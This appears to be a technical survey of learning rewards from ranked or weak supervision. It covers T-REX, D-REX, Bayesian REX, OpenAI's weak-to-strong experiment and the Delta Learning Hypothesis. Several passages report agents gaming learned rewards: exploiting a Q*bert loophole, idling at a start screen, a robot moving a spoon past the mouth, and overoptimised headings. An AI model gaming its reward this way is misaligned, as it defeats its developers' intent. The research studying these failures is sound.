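With the crowd workers' rankings, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five games. The workers' accuracy did not reliably predict which five. In Beam Rider, T-REX matched its result with true rankings even though the workers were 63% accurate, while in Pong it fell below the best demonstration despite 80% accuracy. Which pairs are wrong probably matters more than how many. In a controlled test on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs. The researchers created these errors by swapping neighbours in the ranking, so most involved demonstrations of similar quality.

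Trained on eight sets of demonstrations of three simulated robots moving forward, T-REX travelled further than the best demonstration in seven cases. The exception was the better of two sets for Ant, a four-legged robot, where it covered 7.3 units of distance against the demonstrator's 54.6. Trained on recordings of human novices playing video games, it beat the best player in three of five games. It scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600. Brown and colleagues note that this game, like Hero and Ms Pacman, requires a player to navigate a maze and balance several objectives.

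### How a learned reward can go beyond the best demonstration

A policy that copies the demonstrator's actions usually performs about as well as the demonstrator. But a reward learned from rankings can give its highest scores to behaviour better than any of the examples, as with the proofs ranked by their gaps. Reinforcement learning can then find that behaviour by trying actions the demonstrator never took. Something like this happened with HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot. The worst set of demonstrations showed it crawling, and T-REX learned a similar crawl that covered nearly four times the distance.

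Because the reward applies to each moment, the learner can also combine good stretches from different demonstrations. If one player opens well and another finishes well, a policy can earn high rewards by doing both.

Inverse reinforcement learning, the older way to infer a reward from demonstrations, usually looks for a reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour is close to optimal. This treats the demonstrator's mistakes as intended. Many rewards also meet this condition, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour equally good. Ranking one demonstration strictly above another rules out the zero reward.

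Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, give a condition under which the learner is guaranteed to outperform the demonstrator. The learned reward must be a weighted sum of features of the state, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most one. The features may themselves come from a neural network. The condition is:

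J* − J_demo > Δ + 2d / (1 − γ)

- J* is the expected total true reward of the best possible policy, and J_demo is the demonstrations' average total.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number below one that gives later rewards less weight in these totals.
- d is the largest error of the learned reward in any state.
- Δ compares the trained policy with the best possible one. It is the largest difference between them in the expected discounted total of any feature.

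The guarantee therefore holds only if the demonstrator is bad enough and the learned reward is accurate enough. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, no policy's total discounted reward can exceed 100. An error of at most 0.01 per state makes the last term 2, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. With an error of 0.5 in even one state, the term is 100 and the guarantee never applies. Nobody can check the condition without knowing the true reward. A small Δ also requires the learner to behave much like the best policy already, so the theorem gives conditions for successful extrapolation but can't be used to predict when it will happen.

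### D-REX

The same 2019 paper introduced D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), which needs no one to rank the demonstrations. It works in five steps:

1. Train a clone to copy the demonstrator's actions.
2. Run the clone with increasing amounts of noise. At noise level ε, a random action replaces the clone's choice with probability ε. For Atari the levels were 0.02, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with 20 runs at each.
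3. Rank every run above all runs with more noise.
4. Train a reward network on the resulting pairs, as in T-REX.
5. Optimise a policy for that reward with reinforcement learning.

Adding noise might reveal what the demonstrator was trying to do. Features that become rarer as noise increases probably contribute to the true reward, while features that stay equally common are probably irrelevant.

Partly trained agents again supplied the demonstrations, ten for each Atari game and one for each robot. Brown and colleagues also trained agents on the Atari games with a fixed reward of +1 for every step they survived, to test whether D-REX had learned more than how to stay alive.

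| Task | Best demonstration | Clone | D-REX | Survival reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 944 | 2,072 | – |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | −116 | 973 | – |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 83 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14.0 | 8.6 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 427 | 1,123 | 624 |

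D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, again counting the best of three training runs. It beat the clone everywhere except Pong, and GAIL everywhere except Pong and Hopper. But the survival reward, which uses no demonstrations, also beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, so outperforming the demonstrator in these three games is weak evidence that a method has inferred the demonstrator's goal. Enduro and Seaquest provide better evidence, because an agent can survive indefinitely in those games by doing nothing.

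The Q*bert result is also doubtful, because D-REX exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. T-REX had also found a repeatable trick in this game, luring an enemy off the edge, although its learned reward matched the true score poorly.

D-REX also needed some human help. In early Atari runs, the learned reward often gave a little credit for staying alive, and the agent sometimes sat at the start screen to collect it, so the researchers added four recordings of an agent doing nothing and ranked them last.

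### When more noise doesn't mean worse behaviour

The paper supports its noise assumption with a simple calculation. Suppose each state has n possible actions, of which one is right, and the clone picks the right one with probability c. With noise level ε, the probability of a mistake is

(1 − c)(1 − ε) + ε(1 − 1/n)

With four actions and a clone that is right 70% of the time, the mistake rate rises from 30% without noise to 52.5% at ε = 0.5 and 75% at ε = 1. If the clone is right only 10% of the time, the mistake rate falls from 90% to 82.5% and then 75%. Noise makes behaviour worse only if the clone does better than chance (c > 1/n). Brown and colleagues state this requirement in words, and their demonstrators met it comfortably.

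The calculation assumes that c is the same in every state. But a clone can do well overall and still be wrong every time in one kind of situation, and noise helps there. In the Atari experiments, clones without noise often got stuck, for instance by never releasing a new ball in Breakout after losing one. An occasional random action would have released it, so the lowest noise level was 0.02 instead of zero.

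A consistent error can also pass into the learned reward when the noise ranking is right on average. For example, a demonstrator might steer a robot to a garden gate and always cut across a flower bed. Reaching the gate earns 10 points and crossing the bed loses 4, so the clone scores 6. At a noise level where the robot reaches the gate in 40% of runs and crosses the bed in 40%, the average score is 2.4. More noise means worse behaviour, as D-REX assumes, but it makes crossing the bed rarer as well as reaching the gate, so a reward of +3 for each fits the ranking as well as the true values do. D-REX also ranks a noisy run that reaches the gate by the path, which earns 10 points, below a noise-free run through the flowers. The clone crosses the bed only because it copies the demonstrator, but a policy that learns from the +3 rewards would be trained to cross it.

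None of the D-REX experiments isolated this kind of error. The same risk applies to a later method for language models, which assumes that a weak model's answers are better than an even weaker model's.

In *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) address a different weakness of D-REX, which is that it uses only the order of the noise levels. Given three runs with 0%, 1% and 100% noise, its loss favours a reward for the middle run halfway between the other two, just as it would if that run had 50% noise. They measured performance against noise in ten environments and found an S-shaped curve whose position and steepness varied by task. Their method estimates this curve using an initial reward inferred from the demonstrations, then trains a new reward to match it. On three simulated robots, its policies improved on the demonstrations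 by an average of 163%, 192% and 141%, against 49%, 89% and 39% for D-REX. Since the initial reward favours whatever the demonstrator did, this method has no obvious way to detect a consistent error either.

*Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021) adds that the damage from noise depends on whether it occurs at a critical moment, and that random actions produce only a limited range of bad behaviour.

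### Bayesian REX

T-REX and D-REX each produce a single estimate of the reward, with no indication of how far to trust it on unfamiliar behaviour. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, estimate a distribution over rewards, in which rewards that fit the rankings better are more probable. Their method, Bayesian REX, first trains a network to summarise each screen in 64 features. It then freezes the network and treats the reward as a weighted sum of those features, so it can test new weights without retraining the network. Given 66 comparisons, a laptop could sample 100,000 plausible rewards in about five minutes.

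A developer can score a policy under every sampled reward and look at the low end of the results. In Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing survived for almost 100,000 steps. Its average predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four policies that played the game. But the do-nothing policy's fifth percentile was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the best playing policy. The value of doing nothing varied across the sampled rewards, and the differences added up over the long game.

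The same caution can penalise real improvement. In Breakout, a policy trained on the most probable reward scored 401 points, although the best demonstration had scored only 32. Yet its fifth percentile was −370, lower than the 1.0 of a policy that never released the ball. Both policies behaved unlike anything in the demonstrations, and the rankings contained too little information to distinguish good new behaviour from bad. The researchers then added one recording of each policy, ranked the successful one above all the demonstrations and the idle one below them, and repeated the inference. The fifth percentile rose to 289 for the successful policy and fell to −13.5 for the idle one.

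This correction required a judge who could recognise that the new behaviour was better. Without one, the distribution reflects only the uncertainty that the rankings leave unresolved, and more rankings from a biased supervisor would narrow it around the wrong reward.

### Accurate rewards that extrapolate badly

A reward learned from correct rankings can still fail when a policy is trained to maximise it. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) generated runs by adding noise to expert policies for three simulated robot tasks. They labelled 52,326 pairs using the true reward, so the labels contained no supervisor mistakes. The learned rewards ranked new pairs from the same source with high accuracy, but policies trained on them did far worse than policies trained on the true reward.

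| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored these bad policies above the good ones, so poor optimisation was not the cause. In the feeding task, nearly all the runs approached the patient's mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth, when it should have rewarded a smaller distance. Both shrink as the spoon nears the mouth from the front, but the signed difference is negative behind the head, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and towards the back of the head. T-REX is meant to extrapolate trends beyond the demonstrations, but here the learned reward extrapolated the wrong trend.

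Tien and colleagues found that irrelevant inputs made this worse. When they removed joint angles and speeds from the reward network's inputs in the reaching task, the policy improved drastically. Across their experiments, the reward network's accuracy on held-out pairs was not strongly related to the policy's performance, and in some cases a more accurate reward produced a worse policy.

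## Reward models trained on a weaker model's preferences: OpenAI's 2023 experiment

In the experiments with games and robots, small networks learned a reward from scratch. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a weak supervisor's rankings could instead elicit what a pretrained language model already knew. They released their results in December 2023 and published a revised version at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. Their student models came from the GPT-4 family, which is now several generations old, so the numbers are a poor guide to how current models would perform. Later experimenters adopted the same design, however.

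### A small reward model as the supervisor

The data were human comparisons that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Each item contained a conversation that ended with a user's message, two possible replies, and a labeller's choice between them. The experiment had three steps:

1. Train a small model as a reward model on half of the comparisons, using the human labels. This model is the weak supervisor.
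2. Have it label the other half. It scores both replies, and the label is σ(score of the second − score of the first), its estimated probability that the second reply is better.
3. Train a larger pretrained model as a reward model on these labels, in a single pass through the data.

Burns and colleagues also trained the larger model on human labels and used its accuracy as the ceiling when calculating the performance gap recovered (PGR). A model's accuracy was the share of new pairs in which it preferred the same reply as the human labeller. The largest model used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The researchers did not train a policy on any of these reward models, so the experiment did not measure overoptimisation.

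They ran the same experiment on two other tasks. For the first, they converted 22 language-classification datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, to yes-or-no questions. In the second, the model had to give the best next move in chess puzzles.

| Task | Supervisor's label | PGR with plain training on the weak labels | Effect of a larger student on PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
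| Classification | Probability of "yes" | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess | One move | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, up to more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size | Falls |
| Reward modelling | Probability that one reply is better | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Little change |

Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but in reward modeling the gains were very small. Reward model accuracies, including the ceilings, ranged from roughly 60% to 72%. With a supervisor at 63% and a ceiling of 70%, a PGR of 10% is a gain of 0.7 percentage points.

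A positive PGR also doesn't mean that weak supervision improved the student. Some chess students with much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same pretrained model did without finetuning. These students could still outperform their supervisors and so have a positive PGR, because PGR measures improvement over the supervisor rather than over the student's own performance before finetuning.

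### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues tried several ways to make students copy less. The most successful on the classification tasks was an auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for trusting its own predictions:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, h)

- f is the student's probability that the answer is "yes", and w is the supervisor's.
- h is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The cut-off for rounding moves so that half of the examples in each batch become 1, which matches the balanced datasets.
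- CE is the cross-entropy, a loss that is lowest when f equals the target that follows it.
- α rises from 0 to its final value over the first fifth of training. The final value was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

This is equivalent to training the student on a single target, (1 − α)w + αh. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. Plain training pulls the student's probability down towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training raises the student's probability slightly instead. Once α reaches 0.5, no supervisor label can put the target on the opposite side of 0.5 from the student's rounded prediction. The supervisor therefore has most of its influence early in training, while α is still small.

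With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on classification from about 25% to nearly 80%. Smaller students did slightly worse with it than with plain training, and it lowered accuracy on some datasets. This makes sense because the loss reinforces the student's wrong beliefs as well as its correct ones.

The paper reports no results for this loss on reward models. A developer could try it, since a comparison is also a choice between two options. But the loss pushes predicted preferences towards certainty, which in a reward model means larger differences between scores. Even if the loss made more rankings correct, a policy trained on those scores would respond more strongly to the remaining errors.

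### Intermediate models and finetuning on the task's text

Burns and colleagues also tried bootstrapping, in which the smallest model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels new data for the next, and so on. They used two intermediate models between the supervisor and the final student. Bootstrapping improved PGR in chess, especially for large students, but in preliminary experiments it helped only slightly with classification and not at all with reward models. The researchers suggest that small steps helped in chess because PGR fell as the gap between supervisor and student widened, which did not happen in the other two tasks. An intermediate model that has learned its supervisor's systematic errors will also repeat them in its labels for the next model.

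Only unsupervised finetuning clearly helped the reward models. Before training the student on the weak labels, OpenAI finetuned it to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations and replies, without using the labels for which replies people had preferred. This was meant to make the relevant features more prominent in its representations. Earlier researchers had found, for example, that a model trained to predict the text of online reviews develops a clear internal representation of sentiment.

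This step raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when measured against a ceiling model that had received the same extra finetuning. When the researchers also stopped training when accuracy on the human labels peaked, PGR reached about 30 to 40%, similar to the other tasks. That stopping rule can't be used in practice because it relies on the human labels that the weak supervisor is supposed to replace.

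The text itself may also have helped the student. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that people or stronger models may have written some of the replies, and a student that learns to predict such text sees examples of good answers. A developer whose only source of answers was a weak model would not have that advantage. The training data did not directly reveal the labellers' preferences, though, because it included the replies they had ranked worst.

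### How often students copied their supervisors' errors

When the student was much larger than its supervisor, the reward model's accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the single pass through the data. The student was learning a pattern in the supervisor's mistakes rather than memorising individual labels, since it saw each pair only once. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 5 points for reward models and 15 for classification.

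In all three tasks, students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. For example, if a supervisor is right about 65 of 100 pairs and its student agrees with it on 85, at most 65 of those agreements can be correct, so the student shares at least 20 of the supervisor's 35 mistakes. The actual reward models seem to have copied an even larger share of mistakes, since the paper plots how often they agreed with the supervisor's mistakes on a scale from 70% to 100%.

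Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of other pretrained models, at least from limited data. Copying fewer mistakes didn't increase the performance gap recovered (PGR) much for reward models, perhaps because a larger student's ceiling is also higher, so it has to correct more mistakes to recover the same share of the gap.

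A student's answers can also understate what it has learned. On a subset of the classification datasets, the researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations without changing it. Probes trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy on the original pretrained model and 78% after it had been finetuned on weak labels. Full finetuning on correct labels reached 82%. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answer easier to read from the student's activations, but the student's own answers were noticeably less accurate than the 78% the probe reached. The probe needed correct labels, so it doesn't solve the problem for tasks that nobody can check.

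### Simulated random and systematic errors

The researchers tested which errors students copy by building supervisors whose mistakes they controlled. They trained both as simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of science questions. Each supervisor could use only the first 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 features, while the student could use all of them. A student could therefore reproduce any supervisor exactly by ignoring the features its supervisor couldn't use. These students improved little on their supervisors and shared many of their mistakes.

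The researchers then replaced the supervisors' labels with correct labels, some of which they had flipped at random to match the supervisors' accuracy. Students trained on these labels were far more accurate than the labels themselves. In a third version, the researchers added random flips to the labels of the supervisor with 300 features. The student's accuracy rose to about what that supervisor's had been before the flips, but no higher. Training had averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the theory of noisy comparisons predicts.

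Finetuned language models behaved similarly. For three classification datasets, the researchers made several sets of labels with the same number of errors in different places. One set had random errors, and another had errors on the longest prompts. PGR varied widely between the sets. Students learned to copy the errors on long prompts much faster than they copied a real weak model's errors. With random errors, their accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

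The researchers also tried a loss designed to tolerate label noise, but it did no better than ordinary training. Adding random noise to the weak labels didn't help in the end. They didn't tune these methods fully, but the results are what one would expect if most of the weak model's errors were systematic.

### Why the reward models did worse

Using comparisons as labels did not by itself prevent the student from learning the supervisor's errors, because comparing two replies to the same message removes only the biases that affect both equally. The student was also trained to match the supervisor's preference probabilities, so learning from comparisons in this experiment was a form of direct imitation.

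The experiment can't show whether ratings of the same replies would have worked worse than comparisons. Reward modelling differed from classification and chess in subject matter and training data as well as the form of its labels. Burns and colleagues list the poor result for reward models as an open question, but suggest that pretrained models may not naturally represent which reply people would prefer. The gain from unsupervised finetuning supports this, though the reservation about good answers in the text still applies.

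Noise in the human labels is another possible cause, because people often disagree about which reply is better. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), an earlier OpenAI project, the labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group did so 77.3% of the time. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the paper's own authors agreed with each other only about 60% of the time when choosing the best of four texts, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with hired labellers 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another.

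Disagreement of this size limits the accuracy any reward model can reach. If each labeller independently picks the better answer with probability a, two labellers agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², and agreement of 72.6% implies that a is about 0.84. A perfect reward model would then match a single labeller's choices only about 84% of the time.

But random noise in the test labels doesn't bias PGR downwards. If a share e of the test labels is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy s has a measured accuracy of (1 − 2e)s + e, by the formula already given for flipped comparisons. PGR is a ratio of two differences in accuracy, so the added e and the factor (1 − 2e) both cancel. For example, true accuracies of 70% for the supervisor, 72% for the student and 90% for the ceiling give a PGR of 10%. With e at 0.16, the measured accuracies are 63.6%, 65.0% and 77.2%, and PGR is still 10%. The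 noise does make PGR less precise, because it narrows the measured gap between supervisor and ceiling from 20 points to 13.6.

Noise in the training labels is harder to assess, because it can weaken both the supervisor and the ceiling. Labellers' systematic habits could lower PGR more directly. A large model trained on human choices can learn the labellers' taste in length or style and any house rules they followed. If the small supervisor failed to learn those conventions, its labels couldn't teach them to the student, and pretraining might not have taught them either. A low PGR would then partly reflect facts about a particular group of labellers that the student never learned, rather than a failure to elicit latent knowledge. The paper doesn't separate these possibilities.

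### Two differences from human supervision

Burns and colleagues name two ways their experiment may be easier than supervising a model that surpasses people. One is what they call imitation saliency. Language models learn from human writing and may become very good at predicting what a person would say, including mistakes. The students in the experiment had no comparable training in predicting small language models.

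The researchers tested what happens when copying is easy by adding a sentence to each classification prompt that stated the weak model's answer and asked the student for its own answer. A student could then get a low loss by repeating the stated answer. With plain training, average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 80% to 4.6%, although a few tasks did better. This is an extreme case, but it resembles the human simulator in the vault example.

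The other difference is pretraining leakage. GPT-4's training text probably contained science questions like those in the tests, with human answers, so the knowledge may have been unusually easy to elicit. Superhuman knowledge would not appear in human text in the same way.

An image experiment avoided this problem. AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy on this test, labelled photographs for two newer models that had learned from images without category labels. The researchers froze the newer models and trained a simple classifier on the features of each. The resulting students reached 60.7% and 64.2% accuracy, against ceilings of 63.7% and 74.9%, for PGRs of 58% and 42%. Weak labels can therefore elicit categories that a model has never seen named, although people can still check which objects appear in a photograph.

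### EleutherAI's replication with open models

The research group EleutherAI repeated the classification experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model as supervisor and Llama 3 8B as student. The student beat its supervisor on 21 of the 25 datasets, and on the other four every model was almost perfect. The basic effect was therefore not limited to OpenAI's models.

EleutherAI explains the effect in Bayesian terms. The weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's flawed rules than for the correct ones, since the flawed rules fit the labels exactly. But pretraining makes the correct rules more plausible to the student from the start, and with limited data, that advantage can outweigh the evidence. This also explains why accuracy falls late in training, as evidence for the flawed rules accumulates.

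If so, training methods that rely more on what the student already believes should help. EleutherAI tried several, with mostly negative results:

- **Retraining on the student's labels.** The student relabelled its own training data, and a fresh copy of the same model learned from the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement.
- **Changing the loss.** The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). Two alternatives, one that penalised uncertain predictions and one that skipped examples the student was already confident about, were not convincingly better than ordinary training.
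- **Using probes.** The researchers trained simple classifiers on the student's activations and the weak labels. They used these probes to make predictions directly, to relabel the training data, or to remove the 10% of examples where probe and label disagreed most. All three did worse than plain training on many datasets, though they occasionally did better.

EleutherAI's weak result for the confidence loss is consistent with OpenAI's 2023 experiment, where the loss had little effect at roughly the model sizes EleutherAI used and produced large gains with much larger students. EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already elicit nearly everything the student knows about these tasks, but warns that its negative results may not hold for larger models.

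EleutherAI's replication did not cover reward models. OpenAI's comparison data were proprietary, so outsiders could not repeat that part directly. Le and colleagues later ran a similar experiment on other preference data. EleutherAI's results varied so much between datasets that it recommends using labels more reliable than the supervisor's to check how a student has generalised.

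## Pairing weak answers with weaker ones

OpenAI's student learned to match a weak model's judgement of each pair of replies, including the wrong judgements. A developer can avoid using such judgements by taking the two answers from sources of known rank and always marking the better source's answer as chosen. D-REX ranked robot runs this way, by the amount of added noise. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tried the idea on language models in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They paired a small model's answers with those of an even smaller one, and used the pairs to improve a larger student that was already about as good as either of them, or better.

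The delta is the difference in quality between the chosen and the rejected answer. The hypothesis is that preference training on some natural pairs improves the student beyond the chosen answer, even though that answer is no better than the student's own work and imitating it hurts or at best does nothing. The hypothesis does not cover all pairs, and the researchers also found some that did harm.

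The idea came from a pilot experiment with UltraFeedback, a dataset of model answers scored for quality by GPT-4. The researchers removed all answers by models that ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a public leaderboard, then trained two Llama models on the rest. Supervised finetuning (SFT) on the better answer in each pair lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) on the full pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5. The 3-billion-parameter model fell from 57.8 to 54.0 with SFT and rose to 59.0 with DPO. The answers in this pilot came from weak models, but a strong model, GPT-4, had judged which were better.

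### Three bold headings over two

In a controlled test, Geng and colleagues used the number of bold section headings in an answer as a stand-in for its quality. They asked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for answers with an exact number of headings, checked the counts automatically, and trained the same model on 16,384 examples. They then used new prompts to request bold sections without specifying how many.

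| Training | Average headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Imitate answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| Prefer 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

The model wrote more than three headings before training, and training it to imitate responses with three reduced its count. Training it to prefer three headings over two increased the count almost fourteenfold. The two controls show that the direction of the difference caused this increase. Reversed pairs nearly eliminated headings, and pairs with equal counts changed almost nothing, so DPO doesn't add headings by itself. In one case, imitating examples with nine headings also raised the count to 24.6, which copying alone doesn't explain.

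The experiment also produced a clear case of overoptimisation. In a sample answer from the trained model, nearly every word is a bold heading. A person might reasonably find an answer with three headings easier to read than one with two, but comparing those answers doesn't show how many headings would be too many.

Another experiment used general quality instead of headings. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 50,000 prompts to prefer its own answers to those of the 3-billion-parameter Llama, so the chosen answers were never better than what it could already write. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and training it on the reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2. The order of these results fits the hypothesis, but the gain is small, and the score on one set of reasoning puzzles fell by 1.3 points.

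### Matching data from much stronger models

The main experiment started from Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe for training language models. The student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, had been through supervised finetuning but not preference training. The answers in the original preference data came from a pool of 22 models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, and GPT-4o scored them at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the student and the prompts, but took every chosen answer from one small model and every rejected answer from the next smaller model in the same family, without using a judge to score them. Generating the answers with a 3-billion-parameter model took about 6% of the original computation.

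| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Student's average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The best weak pairs therefore did as well as the original data. Their lead of 0.4 points means little, since the researchers reported the best of five training runs with different random seeds, as the Tülu 3 developers also did. The recipe also worked on another student, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the Qwen pairs and to 54.8 with its developers' own preference data.

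The contrast with imitation is sharpest on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level maths word problems. Before this training, the student solved 76.0% of them, while Llama 3B solved 75.7% and Llama 1B solved 44.4%. Geng and colleagues report that training the student to imitate the 3B model's answers lowered its accuracy to 70.3%, and imitating the 1B model's lowered it to 46.4%. Training the student to prefer the 3B model's answers over the 1B model's raised its accuracy to 81.5%.

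However, the chosen model was often ahead of the student on individual benchmarks even when its average was lower. Llama 3B led on four of the eleven, and the student gained an average of 8.4 points on those and 1.3 on the other seven. Qwen 3B solved 63.1% of the competition problems in the MATH benchmark, about twice the student's 31.2%, so its answers there were not weak compared with the student's. The 1.5B Qwen model is a clearer test because it led only on MATH. The student gained 8.7 points on MATH and an average of 1.35 on the other ten benchmarks. So the student does improve beyond the chosen model, but by less than its overall average gains. Part of the difference could be that the student had more room to improve on several of the tasks where it was behind.

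More than a third of the total gain from the best pairs came from AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers. The student's score there rose from 12.2 to 36.1.

### Model size as a quality label

In these experiments, the only supervision during preference training is the assumption that the larger model's answer is better. To check this assumption, Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the best dataset, and it chose the larger model's answer in 80.5% of pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from labels based on model size. The student trained on GPT-4o's labels also wrote answers about 200 characters longer on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts. The researchers attribute the extra length to model judges' known bias toward longer answers. If so, the student learned a systematic error from the judge.

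Agreement with GPT-4o doesn't establish that the labels are correct. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, checked size labels against known answers for seven pairs of models. Only about a fifth of the response pairs could be ranked this way, and in most of the others, both responses were wrong. Among the pairs that could be ranked, the larger model was right in 84.5% to 89.1% for questions that required searching for information, but only 66.3% to 66.8% for maths problems. Students still improved with labels this noisy. The theory of flipped comparisons predicts that random errors would only weaken the signal.

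The label can also be wrong on average for a particular quality. Geng and colleagues measured how well each model resisted jailbreaking prompts, which try to trick a model into helping with harmful requests. Qwen 3B scored 57.6, worse than Qwen 1.5B's 71.1. Training the student to prefer the 3B model's answers lowered its own score from 90.1 to 74.7, and the researchers suggest that the pairs ranked the answers the wrong way round for this quality. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama pairs also lowered the student's score, to 82.0, even though Llama 3B resisted jailbreaking better than Llama 1B. The original Tülu 3 data lowered it too, to 79.1. The researchers suspect that the prompts shared by all these datasets expose few useful differences in safety.

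A developer therefore has to know which source is better at each thing that matters. For maths or coding, they can learn this from benchmarks with known answers. For a task that nobody can check, they would have to assume that the ranking on checkable tasks carries over.

### Pairs that did not help

To see which pairs work best, the researchers trained the student on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5. The student improved more as the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers grew, but the gains levelled off at a gap of about 0.55. Raising the quality of the chosen answers also helped little once they reached the student's own level. These limits may explain why the expensive Tülu 3 data had no advantage. GPT-4o rated its chosen answers 4.44 on average, against 3.98 for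 Qwen 3B's, but both datasets had gaps above the point where gains level off.

The student got worse when it was trained to prefer the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model. In both cases, the student's probabilities for the chosen and rejected answers both fell, which DPO's loss allows as long as the rejected answers fall further. Geng and colleagues suggest that this does the most damage when both answers are much better than the student's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour. If so, a method intended for weak sources can fail when the sources are too strong. Later experiments with students that had first imitated a weak teacher showed that DPO can also fail when many of the comparisons are unreliable.

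The comparison with imitation has another weakness. In the Qwen experiments, DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model improved the student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, more than SFT on answers from the 72B model. But the student had already been finetuned on strong data, including answers written by people and by GPT-4o, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have reduced the benefit of more finetuning. The experiment also doesn't show that weak pairs could replace strong supervision altogether, because they replaced it only in the last stage of training.

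### A theorem about two weak teachers

Geng and colleagues also prove that a pair of weak teachers can improve a better student in a simple model of learning, logistic regression. Each input x is a list of d independent random numbers, and the task is to answer yes or no. A model is a direction in d-dimensional space, and it answers yes if the input lies on the positive side of that direction. The correct answers come from a true direction θ*. A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and θ*:

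accuracy = 1 − angle / 180°

In the paper's example, the student is 80% accurate and its teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. Their angles are 36°, 54° and 72°, with cosines a₀ = 0.809 for the student, a₁ = 0.588 for the stronger teacher and a₂ = 0.309 for the weaker one.

For each input, training raises the probability of the stronger teacher's answer and lowers that of the weaker teacher's. When the teachers agree, the two effects cancel. When they disagree, the student moves towards the stronger teacher's answer, even if that answer is wrong. On average, the student moves in the direction

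θ₁ − θ₂ = (a₁ − a₂) θ* + (e₁ − e₂)

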